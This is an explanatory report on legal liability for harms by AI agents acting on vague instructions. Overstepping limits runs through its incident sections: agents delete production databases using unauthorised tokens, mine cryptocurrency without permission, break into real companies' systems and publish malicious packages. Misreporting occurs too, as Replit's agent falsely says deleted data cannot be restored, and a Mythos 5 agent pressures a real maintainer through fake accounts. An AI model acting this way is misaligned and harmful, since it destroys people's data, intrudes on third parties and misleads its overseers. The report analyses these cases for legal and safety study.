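# Harms from AI agents that neither obeyed nor disobeyed their instructions

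## What it means for an agent neither to obey nor to disobey, and the law it meets

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and uses software tools to reach a goal a person has set, usually in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools. An agent books the flight, deletes the file or turns down the heating itself, often before anyone has looked at its plan, whereas a chatbot produces text for somebody to read and act on. Anyone injured by an agent's action needs a human being or a company to sue, because an AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing.

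An agent neither obeys nor disobeys when its instruction is vague and it settles the open point in a way that looks sensible at the time. If someone is then hurt in a way that no one had foreseen, it is much less clear who should pay than in other cases. When the agent did what its user asked, the user is the obvious candidate, and when it broke a clear instruction, suspicion falls on whoever built it.

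### Why every instruction leaves gaps

The nineteenth-century jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". The servant has to work out that the money is for the butcher and is not a present, that the meat is for the household to eat, and much else that the housekeeper would feel foolish spelling out. Lieber used the example to show that people interpret one another constantly, even in trivial dealings, and mostly do not notice. American judges still quote the passage, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints.

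Programmers face the same difficulty. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that for any complex system in a complex environment, it is impractical, and perhaps impossible, to list every acceptable behaviour or every constraint. An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open a choice the agent must make to carry it out. Almost every instruction is underspecified to some degree, but the ones that cause trouble leave open a choice on which somebody's safety or money depends.

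People can follow incomplete instructions because they share a background, but AI agents share only part of it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks in which the request looked simple and the difficulty lay in what the user had left unsaid, such as a privacy boundary or the risk of a catastrophe. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

### Following, breaking and filling

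Riedl and Desai use one errand to show an agent obeying, disobeying and doing neither. Someone asks an assistant to send a document by overnight mail. If told to use FedEx, the assistant obeys by using it. If told to spend no more than $100, it disobeys by spending $150. But suppose the person names no courier, allows up to $100 and wants the document delivered by 10 a.m. The assistant finds the US Postal Service at $75 and UPS at $95, and picks UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable lately. That choice is a gap-filling act, because it settles a point the instructions left open and the person neither ordered it nor forbade it.

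The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, addresses each version when the assistant is human. Choosing UPS falls within the assistant's implied authority, which covers whatever the assistant "reasonably understands" the task to require. The assistant who overspent may have to pay the extra $50, but an AI agent cannot owe money.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains why gap-filling is awkward for lawyers. When an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat its conduct as carrying out the intention of the person who gave them. When the agent carries out the instructions in an unexpected way, there may be no human intention behind the particular act. The injured person can still have a case without that intention, since many claims do not depend on it, but the simplest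 reason for holding users responsible for their agents' choices no longer applies.

### Three tests, all of them contestable

A harm falls between obedience and disobedience if the instruction did not address the point at issue, the agent interpreted the instruction reasonably given the information it had, and nobody foresaw the harm. In a real case, lawyers for either side could dispute each of these conditions.

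Even when the user's instructions are silent on a point, the agent usually has other instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's adjustable rules, those of the business that builds on the model, those of the user, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects models doing agentic work to fill in missing details while controlling side effects, for example by avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the objective. On that view, an agent that responds to a vague request with a drastic action has broken a standing rule, even if the user did not rule that action out. It is unclear whether a court would treat a developer's training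 target as an instruction, since the user may never have read it and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully meet it.

Some researchers count unstated limits as binding. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, first with complete instructions and then with versions that blurred or omitted part of them. Every run was scored against the complete set of restrictions, including any the agent had never received. When restrictions were blurred or missing, agents finished the work only 2.1 percentage points less often, but the share of runs that kept within the restrictions fell by 73 points. Benchmark designers can write down the intended limits beforehand, but a judge has only the words of the instructions and their context, and must decide whether a limit the user would have stated if asked counts as one the user set.

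Judging whether an agent acted reasonably requires deciding whose standard applies. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The instruction doesn't mention deletion, but few people would call that reading reasonable. It is harder to judge whether a price is reasonable. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, and point out that after an outbreak of bird flu even a sensible shopper has to weigh a high price against going without a staple.

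A reasonable assistant might also have asked for clarification. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* sorts AI research assistants' responses to vague queries by whether the assistant asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that the query was vague.

An assistant that *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) would class as unaware may still make the choice a careful person would have made, and it is debatable whether a lucky guess counts as a reasonable reading. It is also unclear what information was "available". Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built their tasks so that an agent could discover the hidden constraint by exploring its surroundings, and an agent that never looked can hardly use its ignorance as an excuse. Many agents produce a written chain of reasoning that could serve as evidence, but IMDA warns that such text may not faithfully record how the system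 made its choice.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how it is described. The usual legal standard is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated the harm. What the defendant actually had in mind doesn't settle the question. Courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose trading agent causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company might never have imagined theft, but it could certainly have imagined financial loss. Some members of the working group behind the paper suggested that, since everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that it may cause unexpected harm. Taken literally, that would make almost every harm foreseeable. The same group doubted that this general knowledge would be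 enough without some defined type of harm.

### Who may have to pay

IMDA's paper describes a long chain of businesses, from the makers of models and tools to the firms that assemble them, but three roles cover most disputes. The developer makes the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work in a business or service, and the user gives it the instruction. One company can fill more than one role. Developers have the most control over how an agent behaves in general but know the least about any particular job, and the reverse is true of users.

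These parties can divide the risk among themselves by contract, and the stronger ones tend to shift it to those further down the chain. An injured outsider, such as a neighbour, passer-by or rival business, has no such contract. Under the common-law doctrine of privity, a person generally cannot enforce an agreement between others, so any safety promise the developer made to the user is of little direct help to the outsider. The outsider has to rely on duties that the law imposes without anyone's agreement.

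In England and similar legal systems, the main law that applies is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes English law for new technology, applied this to AI in a Legal Statement of July 2026, which does not bind courts. In the Taskforce's view, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not, if the harm came from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce also thinks a developer's exposure to liability grows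 with how much the system can do without human input.

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may try strict product liability, under which a producer can be liable for a defective product despite having taken every reasonable precaution. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Whittaker reports that England's equivalent statute probably does not cover an AI system that consists purely of software.

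### Two ways out for a defendant

An intervening act (in Latin, *novus actus interveniens*) is a later act that breaks the chain of causation and so ends an earlier actor's liability. A tradesman who carelessly leaves a door unlocked may argue that the burglar caused the loss, and courts assess such arguments partly by how likely the later act was. A user or developer might similarly argue that the agent's choice caused the harm. The analogy is awkward because the burglar is a person who can be held liable for the theft, while the agent is something the defendants built or set going. According to Whittaker's summary, the Taskforce holds that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. When an agent fills a gap in its instructions and the result is surprising, that exception is likely to lead to a dispute over whether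 the harm was foreseeable.

Under the development-risk defence in product liability law, a producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot succeed merely by showing that its own staff did not know about the defect. The defence also concerns the defect rather than the accident, so a developer that did not foresee a particular flood or crash may still have been able to discover the weakness in its product that led to it.

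Both doctrines release a defendant because something could not have been foreseen, but one depends on what a reasonable person would expect and the other on the limits of science. They may not put the loss on the right person, or do so for consistent reasons. If the user escapes liability because the agent's choice was so surprising, and the developer because no test could have revealed the fault, the loss falls on an outsider who had no say in any of it. A court could also hold a user liable for not anticipating trouble from a machine while excusing the company that made it. IMDA's group named accountability, compensation, deterrence and innovation as considerations for deciding who should pay, and suggested looking at who benefits from the agent and how far people could reasonably rely on it. These considerations will not always favour the same party.

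### The heating example

We can apply both doctrines to one invented case. The owner of a flat goes away in January and tells the home agent that controls the heating to "keep the bills down while I am away", without mentioning a temperature. The agent does what a careful house-sitter might do and chooses the frost-protection setting, which keeps the rooms just warm enough to stop pipes from freezing. But one pipe runs through a cold part of the building and is not in any record held by the owner, the agent or its developer. It freezes, bursts and floods the flat below.

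The neighbour who lives there breaks a wrist, at a cost of €12,000. The water also ruins furniture worth €8,000, private data worth €1,000 and client files worth €5,000 that the neighbour kept for work. It never enters the shop next door, but the disruption costs the company that runs it €6,000 in trade. Lawyers call this last loss pure economic loss, which means lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The losses total €32,000, of which €26,000 is the neighbour's. Neither the neighbour nor the company has a contract with the owner or the developer.

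## A coding agent that deleted a company's database, and experiments with vague instructions

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and record-keeping software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The Guardian covered the incident on 29 April, and IMDA cites that report as an example of an agent causing damage despite safeguards. Although nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, the incident is a poor example of an agent filling a gap in its instructions, because the agent guessed despite a standing rule against guessing.

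### The task, the rules and the key

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor's maker had developed the agent, and PocketOS was both deployer and user. A fourth company, Railway, stored the data. IMDA's paper calls companies like Railway tooling providers because they supply the interfaces through which an agent acts.

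The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a login that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database, which paying customers relied on.

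Two written rules are relevant. The first, which included an expletive, was never to guess. The second was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Both rules come from the text the agent produced when Crane asked it to explain itself, and Gizmodo describes them only as instructions the agent apparently received. Crane says they are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Neither rule mentioned storage volumes or tokens, and nobody had told the agent which of the passwords on the machine it could use.

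### What PocketOS lost, and what the companies said

Crane at first thought he had permanently lost three months of data. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

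*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane's post had drawn millions of readers by then, but its account of losing three months of reservations is now out of date. The lasting damage was a weekend of disrupted trade and a good deal of repair work.

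In his post Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of how far the model was responsible. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and had called an old part of Railway's interface. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent as a command took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but the sign-up process did not make clear which one to choose, and the easiest route produced the most powerful token. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its article includes no answer from either.

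### Applying the three tests

A harm falls between obedience and disobedience only if the instructions didn't address the action that caused it. Here the task didn't address deletion, but the standing rules did. By Crane's account, the agent broke the explicit rule against guessing when it assumed that deleting the volume would affect only the staging copy. That rule is too broad to follow literally, because any underspecified instruction forces an agent to guess at something, but this doesn't excuse the guess it made here. It is less clear whether the agent broke the rule about destructive commands. Read literally, that rule covers git commands, and the agent sent its command to a storage company. But anyone who forbids irreversible changes to code would also object to the irreversible deletion of a database.

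The agent's use of the token is a problem even if we leave the rules aside. A human assistant asked to fix a login on a test system would hardly have implied authority to take a key from an unrelated drawer and use it to empty a storeroom.

The second test asks whether the agent's reading was reasonable given the information it had. Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated deletion as "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated", without defending that judgment. The agent could have looked up the command before using it. It later said it had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments or read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this explanation as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to account for a disaster will produce a plausible, apologetic answer whatever the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle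 I was given'* similarly notes that agents can tell users what they want to hear. A log of the commands would be better evidence, although it would show only what the agent did.

The third test, that nobody foresaw the harm, is the hardest for Railway to meet. On 13 April a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes used the same command and mistakenly deleted the one with the production data. The customer's request for help, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, is still on Railway's support forum. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said, and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. So eleven days before the PocketOS incident, Railway knew that one mistaken command could destroy a customer's live data. The harm came about differently when an AI agent sent the command, but it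 was the same kind of harm. According to Crane, Cooper's first public reply was that this should not be possible and that Railway had "evals" for it, meaning tests of how agents behave, which would mean that Railway had already considered the possibility.

The evidence Crane cites against Cursor could also be used against him. His post lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 that the agent kept running commands after a user told it not to run anything. Cursor could ask why a customer who could have found these reports left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

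The rental firms had no part in the deletion. They had contracts with PocketOS but presumably none with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. Most of what they lost was business and staff time, which would probably count as pure economic loss in a claim against those three companies, like the €6,000 the shop lost in the heating example.

### A code freeze and a cryptocurrency miner

The deletion by Replit's agent in July 2025 is a simpler case because the agent disobeyed an instruction. Replit sells an AI coding service, and one of its users, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change anything. Vanlightly recounts that the agent deleted Lemkin's production database anyway and then told him it could not be restored. Lemkin tried to restore it and got his data back, but the false advice could have made the loss permanent. Because the freeze covered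 the deletion, Replit could not argue that its agent had merely filled a gap in the instructions.

The other agent that IMDA's paper mentions alongside PocketOS's belonged to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Forbes reported in March 2026 that it had mined cryptocurrency without permission, and IMDA says it diverted graphics processors to do so. Perhaps no instruction had ruled out mining, since few people would think to forbid it. But it is hard to see what ordinary task could be read as including mining. If an agent were interpreting its instructions whenever it did something they didn't forbid, every bizarre action would count as interpretation. An agent that takes up a project of its own raises a question about how its developer trained and contained it, which has little to do with how the user worded the instructions.

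### Whether deletions still come as a surprise

Similar reports continued after the PocketOS incident. In July 2026, a developer's agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.

In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to go. This took just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). The agent crossed the developer's express limit, apparently because it did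 not recognize that the folders were pointers. Ten earlier jobs of the same sort had gone without trouble. Many people who discussed the case online blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions.

A case from November comes closer to the middle ground. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered them from the version history kept by Dropbox, a storage service outside the agent's reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). People who ask for pages to be renumbered don't normally add a warning not to delete the document, so the instruction didn't address deletion, but hardly anyone would call deleting the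 files a reasonable reading of it.

All these stories became public because someone was angry enough to post them, so they don't show how often agents delete things by mistake. They do show that the risk is well known in the software industry. In *Poll*, written the week of the PocketOS post, the software expert Herb Sutter said he had been regularly hearing of leading agents deleting production data at companies in many industries. AI developers know of the risk too. In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned that rogue agents posed an uncertain legal risk to the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). A warning to investors is not an admission of fault, and it may be too general to make any particular accident foreseeable, but it would make it harder to claim in court that such harm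 was unimaginable.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

Incident reports usually come from the injured party and leave out much of what the agent was doing beforehand. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) draws on complete logs from an experiment with six agents. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

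One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. Later she asked it to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Ash asked for her approval twice, and she gave it both times. It then wiped its own email setup. Its owner had to reinstall the system by hand, and the email with the password was still on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested that she change the password.

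Unlike the agent at PocketOS, Ash asked before acting, and it asked twice. But the person it asked had no authority over the mailbox and nothing to lose if it disappeared. A rule that agents must get confirmation before a drastic step is of little use unless it also specifies who can give that confirmation.

In a second case, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch the file for signs that it was out of date, but didn't specify when to stop. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, it correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down. It still left the two programs running and offered to build a bigger version. The researchers also told Ash and another agent to reply to each other's messages. Nine days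 later the agents were still replying, and had used about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), a small expense that someone else was paying.

The same agent, Ash, had handled a very similar request well. When it was told to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes, reported that everything was stable and stopped. That request did at least include a stopping condition, though Ash had to decide how long to wait.

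Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for weaknesses, not estimating failure rates. A single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their agents were also an early and unreliable setup, tested by people who were trying to break it. The study shows that agents can respond to a modest request with a wildly excessive act, but not how likely this is when the person asking means no harm.

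### How often agents ask

Other researchers have measured only whether an agent asks a question when its task lacks information. Most use programming tasks, because they can remove part of a complete specification and see whether the agent notices. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with a standard set of software repairs. Models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they did ask the user about an incomplete task, they performed as much as 74% better than in runs where they could not ask.

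Newer models still have this problem. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions per task. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. An older method, which wrote several versions of a program and asked about their differences, asked many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones on all four models.

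Training an agent to judge when a question is worth asking helps. *CLEAT* (2026) did this and tested the agent on a collection of everyday instructions, some vague and some complete. The agent asked first on 85.6% of the vague ones, more than any method it was compared with, but still acted without asking on about one in seven. Across all cases, it judged correctly whether a question was needed about 84% of the time.

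Users also have to be able to answer the agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 incomplete software tasks to learn which missing information affected success and which questions a user could realistically answer. A model trained on both points matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. If an agent asked about everything, users would soon tire of the questions and approve whatever appeared on the screen.

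These experiments are easier for agents than ordinary work. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the assistant standing instructions to ask whenever a task is ambiguous, so it tests whether the assistant can follow that advice more than whether it would ask unprompted. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives 100 incomplete projects to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and scores their questions separately from the software they then build. But the client who answers is another AI model, which is always available and never irritated. A real client may be harder to reach, like the owner of the flat in the heating example, who is on holiday.

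### What a failure rate proves

A defendant who says that nobody could have known may mean that nobody knew agents could do this sort of thing, a claim that published results make very hard to defend. The defendant may also mean that nobody could have known this agent would do it on this occasion. That is usually true but often irrelevant, because it is generally enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable.

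Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose a company's agents receive 10,000 vague instructions a year and, like the agent in *CLEAT*, go ahead without asking on 14.4% of them, or 1,440. Suppose also that one in a thousand of these leads to a serious deletion, a figure invented for illustration. The company should then expect 1.44 such deletions a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000144)^10,000, or about 76%. Nobody could say in advance which instruction would cause it, but a manager who had seen the figures and made no backups would have little excuse.

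A company can guard against an act without predicting it. In May 2026, the Railway customer danniel-porto asked Railway's own agent why a database had crashed, and believed that the agent had then erased it (*The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). In an automated reply, Railway pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. Railway's agent only proposes destructive changes, which wait for the user to approve them. Such a delay or approval step works whether the agent's reasoning was sensible, careless or inexplicable, and it places little burden on the company. Once a failure rate is public, a claimant can ask why the defendant had no such safeguard.

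A court should not hold *CLEAT*, *CONTRA* or *SWE-Clar* against anyone for what happened at PocketOS in April 2026, because all three appeared in October. But *Ambig-SWE*, the Replit deletion, *Agents of Chaos* and the complaint on Railway's forum were already public in April. They would be enough to show that a careful company should have expected an agent to act on a bad guess and delete something important.

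Failure rates are much less useful for explaining a particular act. Each rate applies to a particular model with particular tools and prompts, and a new version may do better or worse. Most rates count missed questions or failed software tests, which are not injuries to anyone. Ash stopped sensibly on one monitoring task and left programs running indefinitely on the next, so its owner could not have used even a reliable average to predict which would happen. The claimant still has to prove causation. The development-risk defence also raises a question that courts faced in cases about infected blood, which is whether a producer can be excused when it knows that a risk exists but cannot tell where it will cause harm.

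In the heating example, published research would make it foreseeable that a home agent told to keep the bills down might choose a temperature without asking. That research would help the neighbour a good deal if the agent had picked a setting so low that ordinary pipes froze. But the agent chose frost protection, and the pipe that burst was in nobody's records. Asking the owner about pipes in cold parts of the building would not have prevented the flood, because the owner could not have told the agent about that pipe.

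## Security tests in which agents entered real companies' systems

Unlike the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, the agents in several security tests disclosed between July and September 2026 had been misled about where they were. They had orders to break into computers in a simulation, but their machines could reach the internet, and some of the agents broke into real companies' systems.

OpenAI disclosed the first of these incidents on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July.

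Meta followed on 5 August. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* records that a misconfigured test gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in a real company's service. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning how Meta contained its models and how it decided to loosen their safeguards for tests. A proposal in the US Senate followed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites an NBC News report from September that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

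### Four cases from Anthropic's tests

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four incidents involved capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, the agent must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions incorrectly stated that the agent had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

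In one exercise, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, came across the real company's web service and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records and apparently deleted a user's account. Agents made the same mistake about the same company in four separate runs.

An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's system leaked its login details, and the agent used them to enter the vendor's live database.

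The third agent ran on an unreleased research model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target elsewhere, the agent broke into another company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, then got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

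The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic says it has since notified everyone affected. Neither of its reports mentions a claim for compensation.

### Relying on a false statement

These agents were doing the task they had been set. Their instructions did not specify which computers they could attack, so they had to fill that gap themselves. But they had been told there was no internet access, which seemed to mean that any computer they could reach was part of the exercise. An agent that relies on a false statement from the people in charge has a better excuse than one that guesses. The home agent in the heating example would have had this excuse if the owner had wrongly told it that every pipe in the building was insulated.

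In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the degree to which a model acts as its developer intends. It said its models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so a website's realistic appearance is not good evidence that it is real. Anthropic also pointed out that its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. The OpenAI incident is harder to describe as filling a gap in the instructions, because a sealed environment is a limit even if the instructions don't mention it.

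The Mythos 5 case does not fit Anthropic's first account well. Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it looked for a phone number to get the address and for money to pay for the number. Even in July, Anthropic thought a human participant would have realized from these efforts that this was no longer an exercise.

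In September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the incident.

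This comparison is not entirely fair to the agent, because the copies saw the results without the rest of the record, which included the false statement about internet access. Some of the difference may come from the agent believing its instructions. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged that it might be in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to publishing the package, but in close to none by the time of publication. Between those points, the instructions did not change and the evidence that the internet was real grew.

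### Mistakes about reality and about permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which was to assume that the company it was attacking had agreed to take part in the exercise. When asked, it usually said that the company was real, but in 75% of answers it also said that it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Anthropic replayed parts of this run with small changes. In the unchanged version, the agent engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of those cases involved reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The agent's mistake about permission therefore seems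 to explain much of what it did, and a sentence in the original instructions might have prevented the harm.

The research model was arguably more careful. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it wasn't, and it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another set of replays, the instructions allowed the agent to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When its target disappeared in those replays, it gave up within four turns every time.

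The three models behaved differently, so it is misleading to ask whether "the agents" made a reasonable mistake. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to stop and could not, Opus 4.7 did not ask about permission, and Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it could recognise in isolation. Only the first two look much like agents filling a gap in their instructions, and Opus 4.7 did so carelessly.

### The UK government's replay

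The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, involving agents that ran on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 122 attempts at two exercises, AISI found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

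In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the site hosting the project was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

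The word "unprompted" in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* is only partly right. AISI had asked the agent to attack something, in an exercise that by mistake had no apparent solution, but nobody had prompted it to attack the maintainer. AISI's instructions listed some things as out of scope, but not the maintainer, since no list could include every stranger on the internet. On instructions not to manipulate people, Cyber Daily quotes AISI's explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

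Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI wanted to know whether the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. They went back to the point just before it submitted the code. Agents on long jobs periodically replace their record of the work with a summary, and the researchers inserted into that summary up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue while another program imitated the internet, so that nobody was at risk.

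Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for it, in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Yet when asked directly, after about four additions it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in several other models, though Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

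In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI case, by contrast, one unambiguous line saying that the agent had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The timing may explain the difference. The agent stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. AISI had put its information in a summary of past work, and the model then had many turns in which to carry on.

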